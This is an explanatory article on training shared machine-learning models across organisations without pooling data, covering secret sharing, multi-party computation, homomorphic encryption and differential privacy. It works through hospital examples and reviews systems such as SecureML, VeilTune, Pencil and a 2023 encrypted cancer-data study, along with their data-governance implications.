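# Training shared machine-learning models on encrypted data across organisations, and what it means for data governance

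## Training a shared model without pooling the data

Privacy-preserving collaborative training is a group of methods that let several organisations train one machine-learning model while each keeps its records hidden from the others. A machine-learning model is essentially a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the formula gives good answers on known examples, and more numerous and varied examples usually produce a better model. Cryptography lets organisations train a model on their combined examples without any of them handing over a file.

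### Why organisations want a joint model, and what stops them

Medicine has the clearest examples. Boutros (2026) notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that there may be many patients in total, but their records are held by many separate health systems that cannot easily combine them. Some conditions are also too rare for any one hospital to have enough patients, including acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous failure of the lungs. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* (2025) argues for intensive-care units to train a prediction model together on tens of thousands of patients.

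A model trained at one clinic can be accurate there and poor elsewhere, because it has picked up peculiarities of the site that have nothing to do with the disease. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* (2026) reports that narrow local data also leads to worse predictions for under-represented minorities. As a remedy, researchers with patients from Cologne, Bonn and Munich trained one model to predict from tissue slides which cases of cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, would progress. The hospitals exchanged only the model's parameters. *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* (2025) reports that predictions improved greatly for the Munich patients and became very slightly worse for the other two groups.

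Pooling the records would be easier and would usually work at least as well. *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 review of machine learning in leukaemia, lists privacy regulation, institutional governance and competition as obstacles to pooling. Deleting patients' names does not solve the privacy problem, because researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Competition can prevent pooling even when the data contain nothing about patients. For example, a drug company will not show a rival its library of test compounds.

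Data governance means the rules on who may use data, for what purpose, and who is responsible for it. Official definitions are broader. Verhulst's *Data Governance Toolkit* (2025), a handbook for the UN's Broadband Commission, notes that no definition is universally accepted. It organises the subject around why an organisation holds data, how it makes decisions about the data, who makes and enforces those decisions, and what practices follow. The OECD's *Going Digital Guide to Data Governance Policy Making* (2022) includes technical arrangements as well as legal and institutional ones. By that definition, an encryption scheme is part of data governance because it determines who can read which data.

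Much ordinary data governance depends on inspecting the data. Verhulst recommends that organisations audit their data for bias, make sure the data represent the people concerned and keep track of where they came from. An auditor with access to a pooled database can check all this. When several organisations train a model on data that nobody may see in full, these checks must be done in other ways, and it is less clear who is responsible for the finished model.

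### How training works, and how the data can be split

Training proceeds in small steps. The computer runs the model on a batch of examples and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter, and moves each parameter in the direction opposite to its gradient. The update is θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter of 0.50 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.48. The computer repeats this for batch after batch until the loss stops falling.

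The gradient over many records is the average of the individual records' gradients. Three hospitals can therefore each compute a gradient over their own patients, and the average of the three, weighted by the number of patients, equals the gradient over the pooled data. They need only a sum to combine their data. In practice, parties often take several training steps alone before combining results. *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a common method called Federated Averaging: a server sends out the current model, each party trains it for a while on its own data, and the server averages the resulting parameters and starts again. This takes fewer messages, but the result is no longer exactly what training on pooled data would give.

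All this assumes that the parties hold different records with the same fields, as when several banks each have full transaction data for their own customers and want a joint fraud detector. Engineers call this horizontal partitioning, because horizontal lines would divide the combined table into the parties' portions. In vertical partitioning, the parties hold different fields about the same people. NIST's *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) gives the example of a bank that has a customer's transactions and a credit agency that has the same customer's credit rating. With this split, neither side can train a useful part of the model alone and merge it afterwards. They must first match their records person by person, without showing each other their customer lists, and then compute each step jointly. Both splits can occur together, as when a payment network holds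 the transactions and many banks hold the account details.

### What each technique hides, and from whom

In federated learning, each party keeps its own data and sends out only model updates. An update, often a gradient, is the change to the model's parameters that a party computes from its own data. A server called the aggregator combines the updates. The aggregator and the other parties do not receive the raw records, but the updates can reveal them. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reproduces training images that researchers recovered almost perfectly from updates alone.

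Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives them to different computers. Recovering the number requires enough of the shares. The simplest version requires all of them, while others set a lower threshold. The standard threshold method uses a curve, which is a straight line if any two shares should be enough. The owner draws a random line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each computer a different point from elsewhere on the line. Any two computers can combine their points to work out the line and the secret, but one point alone is equally consistent with every possible secret. A threshold lets the work continue if a computer fails, but it also means fewer computers need to collude to read the data.

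Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a general class of protocols that let several parties compute an agreed result from private inputs without learning anything else, including each other's inputs and any intermediate values. Many MPC protocols begin with secret sharing, which splits each input into shares held by different computers, and then calculate on the shares. Each computer can add shares by itself, but the computers must exchange messages to multiply.

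Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without seeing the data, and decrypting the output gives the result. A scheme that can handle any calculation is called fully homomorphic (FHE). Whoever holds the decryption key can read anything encrypted under it. NIST explains that the easiest arrangement is to give the key to an extra participant who decrypts only totals and never colludes with the aggregator, but such a participant is often hard to find. Alternatively, the parties can each hold a share of the key, so that decryption requires all of them or an agreed number.

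In federated learning, secure aggregation reveals the sum of the parties' updates but hides each party's update from the aggregator and the other parties. Engineers can build it from secret sharing, homomorphic encryption, or random masks that cancel out in the total.

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), distinguishes two ways to use encryption in training a shared model. In federated learning, each party trains on its own readable data and encrypts only the updates. In outsourced learning, the parties send encrypted data to servers that carry out the whole training without being able to read it. Federated learning takes much less computation because the servers only have to add the updates, but it exposes the combined update after every round, which outsourced learning can keep hidden. The survey also separates the roles of owning the data, doing the computing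 and receiving the result. One organisation may fill all three roles, or a hospital may own data and leave the computing to others, whom it then has to trust to some degree.

### Three hospitals and one sum

Suppose three hospitals want to know the total number of their patients who had a certain complication last year. Hospital A had 120, Hospital B 85 and Hospital C 240, and none will disclose its figure. Each runs one computer. They agree to calculate modulo 1000, which means adding or subtracting 1000 until the result is between 0 and 999, so 1,120 becomes 120 and −952 becomes 48.

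Hospital A splits its number, 120, into three shares that add up to 120 modulo 1000. It picks two at random, 417 and 655, and calculates the third as 120 − 417 − 655 = −952, which is 48 modulo 1000. It keeps 417 and sends one of the other two to each of Hospitals B and C, which do the same with their own numbers. Each hospital then adds up the three shares it holds and publishes the sum.

| | Number | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C |
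|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 120 | 417 | 655 | 48 |
| Hospital B | 85 | 302 | 911 | 872 |
| Hospital C | 240 | 530 | 77 | 633 |
| Published sum | | 249 | 643 | 553 |

The published numbers add up to 1,445, which is 445 modulo 1000, the same as 120 + 85 + 240. The order of addition makes no difference, so adding down the columns and then across gives the same total as recovering each hospital's number and adding those. But nobody recovered the individual numbers. Computer A received only one share of Hospital B's number, 302, which would have been equally likely if the number had been 700.

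A model update is a long list of numbers, and the hospitals would treat each entry in the same way. Most entries are fractions, and some are negative. *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), a software library for machine learning under MPC, handles fractions by multiplying every value by a large fixed factor and rounding to a whole number. With a factor of 100, an entry of −0.37 becomes −37, or 963 modulo 1000, and the parties agree to read the upper half of the range as negative numbers. The modulus has to be large enough for the largest possible total. With a modulus of 1000, the protocol would report a total of 1,445 cases across the hospitals as 445.

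### What "secure" means

Cryptographers give the claim "nobody learns anything more" a formal definition. Lindell's *Secure Multiparty Computation* names two basic requirements: privacy, meaning that each party learns only its own output, and correctness, meaning that the output is right. Privacy is usually defined precisely through simulation. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (Heilmann, Althaus and colleagues, 2025) describes parties with inputs x₁, …, x_N that compute outputs (y₁, …, y_N) = f(x₁, …, x_N). A party's view is the set of messages it receives during the protocol. The protocol is secure if, for each party n, an efficient program that knows only x_n and y_n could produce a simulated view that nobody can feasibly tell from a real one.

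The hospitals' sum passes this test. Hospital A's input is 120 and its output is 445. In the real run it receives the shares 302 and 530, then reads the published sums 643 and 553. A forger who knows only A's side could draw two random shares, say 118 and 764, which would make A's own sum 417 + 118 + 764, or 299 modulo 1000. The forger draws the second published sum at random, say 36, and sets the last one to 110 so that the three add up to 445. These invented messages have the same probabilities as the real ones, so Hospital A could work out anything it learns from the real messages from 120 and 445 alone. It can still subtract its own 120 from the total and learn that the other two hospitals had 325 cases between them.

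### Whom the parties must trust

A security claim holds only against a stated kind of opponent. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A malicious participant may break the protocol in any way. Participants of either kind may also collude, pooling what they hold to learn what none could learn alone, so a full claim includes the number of colluders the protocol can withstand.

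The hospital protocol protects well against curious participants. If Hospitals A and B combine their shares before the total is published, they hold two of C's three shares, 530 and 77, and the missing one could be anything. Knott and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for CrypTen, in which the data stay private even if all the parties but one collude, provided that they follow the protocol. The scheme of Heilmann and colleagues uses shares with a threshold and withstands collusion by at most half of the parties. Once the total of 445 is published, however, A and B can subtract their own figures and get C's, 240. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the hospitals agreed to publish the total and C's figure follows from it. With ten hospitals, two colluders would learn only the sum of the other eight.

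Malicious behaviour does more damage. If Hospital C's computer publishes 653 instead of 553, everyone computes 545, and nobody notices because every published number looks random anyway. Hospital C can also wait until the others have published, work out the total and then stop responding, so that the others never get it. Protocols that verify each step can catch the false sum, with extra computation and communication, and if most of the computers are honest, these protocols can also guarantee that everyone gets the result. But Hospital C could still enter a false number of cases, such as 740, at the start. Plain MPC can't prevent this, because it is designed only to do as well as a trustworthy outsider who collected the numbers and announced the total, and C could have lied to the outsider too. The parties would have to require inputs that someone has vouched for beforehand, for instance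 with a digital signature that the protocol checks. This leaves a gap in data governance, because the secrecy that protects honest records also hides false ones.

How much good behaviour to assume is a matter of judgement. Knott and colleagues assumed honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but may try to learn from the data they see, because protection against malicious parties is slower. The assumption is reasonable between hospitals that have contracts and reputations to lose, but weaker between commercial rivals. It does not cover a hacker who has taken over one hospital's server, because a contract would not deter them.

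### Input privacy and output privacy

The methods described so far protect the data while the computation runs, which is called input privacy. Output privacy protects against someone learning about the data from the finished model. Encryption during training gives only input privacy, however strong the encryption and however honest the parties, because somebody decrypts the model at the end and uses it.

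A finished model can reveal a good deal about its training data. Large neural networks often memorise parts of that data, and NIST shows pictures and text that researchers extracted from trained models without observing the training. A more limited attack, membership inference, tells whether a given record was in the training data, typically because the model is more confident about records it was trained on. If all the training records came from patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was among them reveals their diagnosis. In federated learning the exposure starts before training ends, since the parties see a new combined model after every round.

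The strongest known form of output privacy, according to NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), is differential privacy: adding calibrated noise so that any one record has a provably limited effect on the result. Formally, take two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

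Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε at 0.1 and δ negligible, one patient's participation makes any given result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. To achieve this in training, the computer usually caps the length of each record's gradient, which limits that record's influence, and then adds random noise before updating the parameters.

Cryptography can reduce the total noise needed for differential privacy when the parties add it themselves. If each of n parties adds enough noise to protect itself alone, the noise accumulates. Capano and colleagues point out that the error for a simple count grows with the square root of n, so 10,000 parties would get roughly 100 times the error of noise added once to the total. Adding it once would normally require a trusted outsider who sees the exact total. Under secure aggregation, each party can instead add a small portion of the noise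 to its own update. Each portion is too small to protect an update by itself, but encryption hides the individual updates, and the portions add up to the full amount of noise in the sum. The guarantee then depends on every party adding its portion.

Noise makes a model less accurate, and larger models need more of it. NIST describes a partial solution, which is to train first on public data without noise and then finish training on the private data with noise. Capano and colleagues' systematic literature review selected 22 works that combine cryptography and differential privacy in joint training. Parties that use both have to agree on ε, which is a data governance decision because it sets how much of each patient's privacy they will give up for a more accurate model.

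## SecureML and its successors, which train on secret-shared data

The three hospitals needed only addition to get their total. Training also needs multiplication and comparison, which require the computers holding the shares to exchange messages constantly. *SecureML*, a 2017 paper by Mohassel and Zhang from Visa Research and the University of Maryland, presented the first system that trained a neural network entirely on shares.

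In SecureML, any number of data owners split every record into two random-looking shares and upload one share to each of two servers. The owners can then go offline while the servers train the model. The data can be partitioned horizontally or vertically, because the servers work on one shared table either way. The servers can combine their shares of the trained model, or keep it in shares and use it in that form. The privacy guarantee holds against an honest-but-curious attacker who controls one server and any number of the owners, but if the two servers collude, they can read everything.

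### One training step on two servers

The simplest model in SecureML is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each field of a record by a parameter and adding up the results. One training step on a batch of records is

θ(new) = θ(old) − (η / |B|) × Xᵀ(Xθ − y),

where X is the table of records in the batch, y the correct answers, |B| the number of records (128 in most of the tests), and η the learning rate. Xθ gives the predictions. Each server subtracts its shares of y from its shares of the predictions, without any messages, and so holds shares of the errors. Multiplying the errors by Xᵀ gives the gradient. A step therefore needs two matrix multiplications that involve both servers, and everything else is local.

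Fractions complicate the multiplications. The servers scale every value up by a power of two and calculate modulo 2⁶⁴, so the product of two scaled numbers carries the scale twice. With a scale of 100, for example, 0.25 × 1.20 becomes 25 × 120 = 3,000, and the last two digits have to be dropped to give 30, which represents 0.30. This step is called truncation. Earlier systems did it inside a slow cryptographic circuit. Mohassel and Zhang instead let each server cut the last digits off its own share, and proved that the recombined result is almost always within one unit in the last place. Occasionally the shares wrap around the modulus in the wrong way and the result is far off. For a typical regression, the chance of this happening even once during training is below one in 2,000. The servers also choose η / |B| to be a power of two, so that multiplying by it only requires cutting off a few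 more digits.

Logistic regression, which predicts a probability, also passes each prediction through the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Exponentials and divisions are very slow on shares, so Mohassel and Zhang replaced the curve with three straight pieces: 0 when u is below −½, u + ½ in the middle, and 1 when u is above ½. They tested the replacement with ordinary, unprotected training on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It reached 98.62 per cent accuracy, against 98.64 for the true sigmoid. Earlier work had used a low-degree polynomial, which reached only 42 per cent because a polynomial grows without bound where the sigmoid levels out.

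### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Suppose the servers hold shares of 6 and 7 and want shares of the product. Beforehand they have received shares of a multiplication triple: two random numbers a and b, and their product c. In this example a = 4, b = 9 and c = 36, and neither server knows any of the three. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of 6, and its share of b from its share of 7, and publishes the two differences. Put together, these give 6 − 4 = 2 and 7 − 9 = −2. The product is then

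(4 + 2) × (9 − 2) = 36 + 2 × 9 + (−2) × 4 + 2 × (−2) = 36 + 18 − 8 − 4 = 42.

In this sum the secret numbers 36, 9 and 4 are multiplied only by the public numbers 2 and −2, so each server can compute its part alone. Here are the shares, modulo 1000.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 6 | 731 | 275 | 6 |
| Share of 7 | 148 | 859 | 7 |
| Share of a | 520 | 484 | 4 |
| Share of b | 67 | 942 | 9 |
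| Share of c | 390 | 646 | 36 |
| Published: 6 − a | 211 | 791 | 2 |
| Published: 7 − b | 81 | 917 | 998, meaning −2 |
| Share of the product | 480 | 562 | 42 |

Server 1 computes its last entry as 390 + 2 × 67 − 2 × 520 − 4 = −520, which is 480 modulo 1,000. Only one server may add the public −4, so Server 2 leaves it out and gets 646 + 2 × 942 − 2 × 484 = 1,562, which is 562 modulo 1,000.

An observer who sees the published 2 learns only that the secret is two more than a. Had the secret been 500, a would have been 498, and a random draw from 0 to 999 is as likely to give 498 as 4. Each random number must mask only one secret, because if the same a masked two, the gap between the published values would equal the gap between the secrets. Reusing a mask on the same secret is harmless, so SecureML's servers mask the whole table of records once, publish the masked table, and reuse it whenever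 a record comes up again in training.

Making the triples is the slow part of SecureML. For 10,000 records with 1,000 fields each, 76 MB of data, the servers could make them using homomorphic encryption in about 1,600 seconds, sending 100 MB. They could also use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver picks one of a sender's two messages and the sender does not learn which. This took 80 seconds on a local network but sent 19 GB, so it needed over an hour between servers on the east and west coasts of the United States. The data owners could also make the triples, in about 4 seconds, but then a server that colludes with a single owner can learn about the other owners' data. CrypTen, the library by Knott and colleagues, gets its triples from a trusted third party. Whoever supplies the triples must not collude with the servers, because anyone who knows that a is 4 and sees the published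 2 knows that the secret is 6.

### Comparisons and the network

Neural networks apply a simple non-linear function between their layers, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU is one of the least demanding operations on readable data but one of the most demanding on shares. With a modulus of 1000, the shares 731 and 275 stand for 6, while 731 and 265 add up to 996, which stands for −4. Server 1 holds 731 in both cases, so it can't tell the sign from its own share. The sign depends on the sum of the two shares, including every carry from digit to digit, so the servers have to do that addition bit by bit under encryption.

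SecureML computes the non-linear steps with a garbled circuit, in which one server encrypts the truth table of every logic gate and the other evaluates the gates without learning what the values mean. CrypTen converts the shares into shares of single bits and adds those, which takes several rounds of messages because the carries depend on each other. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same imbalance in later systems, where matrix multiplications on shares add little overhead while the non-linear steps, though far fewer, need the heavy cryptography.

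Once the triples were ready, SecureML trained a linear regression on a million records of 784 fields in 22.3 seconds on a local network. Logistic regression on the same records took 149.7 seconds, and it differs only in needing a small comparison circuit for each prediction.

Distance between the servers slows training even more. With one server on each coast, the linear regression took 2,292 seconds, of which only about 20 went on calculation. Two passes over a million records in batches of 128 make 15,625 steps. Each step needs two exchanges, one after the other, and each exchange took 72 milliseconds, which adds up to 2,250 seconds of waiting. Faster processors could have saved only the 20 seconds or so of calculation, but larger batches shortened training because they pack the same work into fewer exchanges.

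Batching has limits, since the volume of data then takes over. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, measured inference only, meaning the use of a finished model, with BERT-Base, a language model of 110 million parameters. Processing one text at a time on shares took 8.2 seconds on a local network and 232 seconds on a long-distance link of 70 MB per second. Increasing the link's capacity about 700 times only cut this to 182 seconds, because nearly all of it was delay. When they processed 128 texts together, the same increase in capacity made the system about 15 times faster. (Fully homomorphic encryption has the opposite profile, with few messages and very heavy calculation. It took 149 seconds per text on any network.)

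This explains why SecureML's neural network was much less practical than its regressions. The network had only two hidden layers of 128 neurons and was trained on the 60,000 MNIST images. These are its training times on a local network. The preparation times in the first two rows are extrapolations. The "square" rows replace ReLU in the hidden layers with u², which needs a multiplication instead of a comparison.

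| Who makes the triples | Function | Preparation (s) | Training (s) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The servers | ReLU | 290,000 | 4,240 | 82 |
| The servers | Square | 320,000 | 653 | 89 |
| The data owners | ReLU | 14,951 | 10,332 | 7.0 |
| The data owners | Square | 16,784 | 4,260 | 5.8 |

SecureML's headline training time of 21,000 seconds is in the bottom row, which has the weaker guarantee against collusion. The network reached 93.4 per cent accuracy with ReLU, compared with 94.5 per cent for ordinary training. Ordinary training of a network this small takes about a minute on a present-day laptop, so SecureML was several hundred times slower at best, and several thousand times slower when the servers made the triples. Between the two coasts, each step took about 30 seconds plus 2,200 seconds of preparation, so the roughly 7,000 steps needed for training would take about six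 months.

### Three servers and graphics processors

ABY3, a successor to SecureML, adds a third server, which removes the need for triples. It splits each number into three shares and gives each server two of them, so that any two servers together hold all three. *PraxiMLP* (Tao, Peng and Zhu, 2025) explains the multiplication. For example, 6 could be split into 1 + 2 + 3 and 7 into 4 + 1 + 2, though real shares would be large random numbers. Multiplying the two sums gives nine small products, and at least one server holds both factors of each. The first server holds 1 and 2 from the 6 and 4 and 1 from the 7, and computes 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13. The other two get 9 and 20 in the same way, and the three results add up to 42. Each server adds a random number to its result and sends that single value to its neighbour. The three random numbers add up to zero, so they don't change the total.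 ABY3 also has faster ways to convert between shares of whole numbers and shares of bits, which comparisons need.

Falcon, another three-server system, builds on ABY3 and also protects against a malicious server. According to Knott and colleagues, it can train AlexNet and VGG, two image-recognition networks far larger than SecureML's. It does not check whether the data that owners supply are accurate. In all of these three-server systems, any two servers that collude can expose the data.

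Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up the arithmetic, but their fast routines work on floating-point numbers, while shares are 64-bit whole numbers. CrypTen splits each number into four 16-bit pieces, multiplies the pieces as floating-point numbers, which is exact at that size, and adds up ten partial products. Knott and colleagues classified an image in two to three seconds this way, with all the parties' programs running on a single machine. That timing is for inference, but they write that their results for training were very similar. Piranha is another general framework for training on shares with GPUs.

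Much of the later work also measures only inference, which takes far fewer computing resources than training. *SecONNds* (2025) reports 2.8 seconds and 420 MiB of traffic to classify one image. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) shrinks a model that predicts how drugs bind to proteins to less than a quarter of its size so that two servers can run it on shares.

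In *Realizing private and practical pharmacological collaboration*, Hie, Cho and Berger (2018) trained a neural network on secret-shared data to predict which drugs bind to which proteins. Their protocol finished within days on a realistic dataset of more than a million known interactions, and laboratory tests confirmed some of the new interactions that the network predicted. A few days of computing is a minor delay for a drug company that normally waits years for a result.

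Some recent speedups come from weakening the definition of security. Tao and colleagues report training about five times faster over long distances than mainstream systems, because their shares are ordinary real numbers and need no conversion to bits. But they promise only "practical security", which requires that an attacker's inferences about a secret still leave infinitely many possible values, or too many to search. Peng, Li and Tao (2025), in *EVA-S2PMLP*, use a similar definition for two parties and a helper server. Such a definition is much weaker than the simulation test that the hospitals' sum passed, because some of the remaining values can be far more likely than others. To apply ReLU, for instance, Tao and colleagues' servers turn a secret into three factors, two of them random, and two of the servers receive the third. If the secret is zero, the third factor is also zero, so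 those two servers learn the secret.

### Fine-tuning a language model on shares

By 2025 the models of interest had hundreds of millions of parameters, far too many to train from scratch on shares, so research moved to fine-tuning, which adapts a public pretrained model to a new task. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies fine-tuning to federated learning, keeping both the updates and the model's parameters in shares, and reports a 2.23-fold speedup over earlier secret-sharing methods.

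*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) involves one data owner and one model owner, who act as the two servers themselves. They start from RoBERTa-large, a public language model of about 355 million parameters, and train only an adapter, an add-on of about 130,000 parameters in its last eight blocks. The data owner runs the earlier blocks alone on readable text, since those blocks are public. The two owners do the rest of the computation on shares, including the gradient and the update, and only the model owner receives the finished adapter. The protocol assumes both owners are honest-but-curious, and a dealer who colludes with neither supplies the triples.

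The results below are for a local network on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to sort into positive and negative. Xie and colleagues took the figures for the other two methods from earlier work that used different hardware.

| Method | Time (hours) | Traffic per party (TB) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all parameters on shares | 65.9 | 67.4 | 85.4 |
| *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which avoids computing gradients | 8.8 | 14.2 | 88.1 |
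| Xie and colleagues | 2.5 | 3.9 | 86.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reached 86.7 per cent, so the secrecy barely reduced accuracy. On the other three tasks VeilTune was more accurate than SecP-Tuning, by 12 points on one of them. But the training set had only 32 sentences, and the 2.5 hours cover 150 small steps and exclude preparing the triples. The same steps on readable data take about a minute at most on one of the GPUs used, so the slowdown is at least a hundredfold. On a slower link, with a fifteenth of the capacity and 50 times the delay, the run took 27.7 hours.

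The truncation failures that SecureML could ignore became a serious problem at this scale. Each training step now truncates millions of values, and a failure occurred in about 10 per cent of steps on SST-2 and half of those on another task with longer texts. Xie and colleagues found that a failure produces extremely large gradients, so their protocol checks for these and cancels the step, using a secret bit so that neither party learns which steps were cancelled. Without this check, accuracy on a third task fell from 65.7 to 52.7 per cent, about what guessing would give.

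They also found a leak in earlier protocols, including SecP-Tuning, which show the data owner some intermediate results at every step. A data owner could use the internal values for one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the secret adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. A copy built from the final prediction scores alone agreed on about 94 per cent. This does not contradict the earlier security proofs, which allowed those values to be revealed.

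### Who runs the servers

Most of these systems depend on servers not colluding, which cryptography cannot enforce. Two servers can reconstruct the data by adding their shares together, and because this requires no message within the protocol, the data owners would not notice. The servers could also do this years later if they keep their shares, for instance after one operator buys the other.

Mohassel and Zhang suggest that the servers could represent different groups of data owners. Their examples are payment networks, where banks and large merchants already have fast dedicated links, and international organisations that run servers in different countries under separate administration. Rival banks are reasonably good candidates, since neither wants the other to see its customers' data. But the two banks that run the servers could still combine their shares to reconstruct everyone else's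 records without revealing their own. Two offices of one organisation are not really separate if the same head office can give orders to both.

Cloud hosting makes it harder to keep the shares apart. Suppose two independent operators each rent a machine from the same cloud firm. Neither can see into the other's machine, but the firm administers the hardware under both. Unless something in the hardware shuts it out, the firm can copy both memories and add the shares to recover the data. An intruder with the firm's administrator access could do the same, and a court order to the firm would reach both sets of shares. None of this would require the operators to breach their contracts with the data owners. SecureML's own tests ran on two machines rented from Amazon, which is fine for a benchmark but would be a poor way to protect patients' data.

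Huang and colleagues treat long-distance links as the normal case for MPC, because non-collusion is hard to guarantee when one provider controls all the servers in one place. Almost all the fast figures come from local networks, where non-collusion is least believable. For VeilTune the more realistic figure is 27.7 hours rather than 2.5. Traffic between separate providers also costs money, but not a prohibitive amount. At the $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues took from Amazon's prices, VeilTune's 3.9 TB comes to about $80 per party.

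All the data owners could instead act as servers, with shares that are useless unless all of them are combined. Nobody then has to trust an outsider, but each new participant adds computation and traffic. *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having only two parties work at a time. In its example, banks want to detect money laundering using phone companies' records. The party that owns the model works with one data owner at each training step. The two keep every intermediate value in shares between them and use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications. After each step, the model owner receives the new parameters in readable form and can take them to a different data owner for the next step with no added computation or traffic. Only the model owner and the data owner ever hold shares of the data owner's records, so colluding with a third party could not reveal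 them directly.

Pencil trained simple image networks on MNIST within 5 hours. It fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, within 8 hours on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Liu and colleagues measured Pencil's throughput at 10 to 260 times that of earlier systems with comparable guarantees. Small MNIST networks normally train in a few minutes, so training them with Pencil is roughly a hundred times slower.

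Pencil gives up secrecy during training. The model owner sees the parameters before and after each step, and the difference is one data owner's update from one batch. Researchers have reconstructed training images from updates of this kind. The data owners can add noise to their updates, and Liu and colleagues report that the attacks they tried did not succeed. The data owner also sees the model's predictions for its own records at every step. Xie and colleagues did not attack Pencil, but they were able to copy an adapter from other protocols using prediction scores alone. The risk of copying may not matter much to a hospital that only wants to keep its patients' records private, but a company that treats its model as a trade secret would have reason to worry.

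## The 2023 cancer-data study, which trained on data encrypted under a shared key

Geva, Gusev and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on encrypted patient records, with the decryption key split among several parties, in *Collaborative Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Oncological Data using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*. Homomorphic encryption with a single key needs only one computer for the calculation, but whoever holds the key can read everything. SecureML and its successors protect data only while two or three servers keep their shares separate, and the servers exchange messages at almost every step. The researchers worked at Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and Duality Technologies, a company that sells software for encrypted analysis.

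Eleven of the 21 authors had a Duality affiliation, and in the same year Duality (2023) published a marketing case study about its partnership with the Tel Aviv hospital. In the main experiment, the team divided the columns of published data on kidney-cancer patients between two imaginary owners, so no separate organisations took part. The team also used real records of colorectal-cancer patients, but only from the Tel Aviv hospital. The running times come from an earlier test with an ordinary, undivided key. The paper is good evidence that the method gives correct answers in a tolerable time, but it doesn't show whether two real institutions would agree to use it.

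### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Most of the calculations use CKKS, an encryption scheme named after the initials of its four inventors. Cheon, Kim and colleagues designed it in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* for data such as measurements, which already contain small errors. Encryption adds a small random error, called noise, to every message. Without it, an attacker with enough ciphertexts (encrypted messages) could find the key by solving linear equations. Earlier schemes kept the noise separate from the message so that they could remove it exactly, but this meant that rounding required a lot of computation. CKKS leaves the noise in the last digits of the message and treats it as another rounding error.

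A toy version can work modulo 100,000 with a scale of 1,000, so that 2.5 becomes 2,500. Suppose the secret key is 857. To encrypt, the computer draws a random number a, say 41,236, and multiplies it by the key, which gives 39,252 modulo 100,000. It then computes b = 2,500 + 3 − 39,252, where the 3 is noise, which gives 63,251 modulo 100,000. The ciphertext is the pair (41,236, 63,251). Someone with the key multiplies a by 857 again, adds b and gets 2,503 modulo 100,000, which is 2.503 after dividing by the scale.

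In the real scheme, a, b and the key are each a list of coefficients, 65,536 long in the training test, and the modulus is far larger. A ciphertext of that size can hold 32,768 numbers, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. The ages of everyone in a clinical trial would fit in a single ciphertext. Without this packing, CKKS would be too slow to be practical.

Adding two ciphertexts adds the messages. Multiplying them causes the same scaling problem as multiplying shares. For 2.5 × 2, the product of the scaled and noisy values might be 2,503 × 2,001 = 5,008,503, which includes the scaling factor of 1,000 twice. CKKS divides this by 1,000 and rounds it to 5,009, but this step also divides the modulus by 1,000. A ciphertext that starts with a modulus of 10¹⁷ is down to 10⁵ after four successive multiplications, and the next product, at around five million, would wrap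 around and become meaningless. A fresh ciphertext therefore allows only a fixed number of successive multiplications, which cryptographers call levels.

### A key that nobody holds whole

In Geva and colleagues' scheme, each key holder draws its own random share of the key. The key is the sum of the shares, and nobody computes it. Suppose Hospital A draws 312 and Hospital B draws 545. They agree on a public random number, again 41,236, and each publishes one number computed from its share.

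| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Sum modulo 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key share (secret) | 312 | 545 | 857, which nobody computes |
| 41,236 × key share | 65,632 | 73,620 | 39,252 |
| Noise | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Published: noise − product | 34,369 | 26,382 | 60,751 |

The pair (41,236, 60,751) is the public key. It is an encryption of zero, so anyone can add 2,500 to its second number and get the earlier ciphertext of 2.5. Real encryption first scrambles the public key with fresh randomness, since otherwise anyone could subtract 60,751 and read the message. The hospitals also jointly make auxiliary keys, which the computer needs to multiply ciphertexts and to move numbers around inside them.

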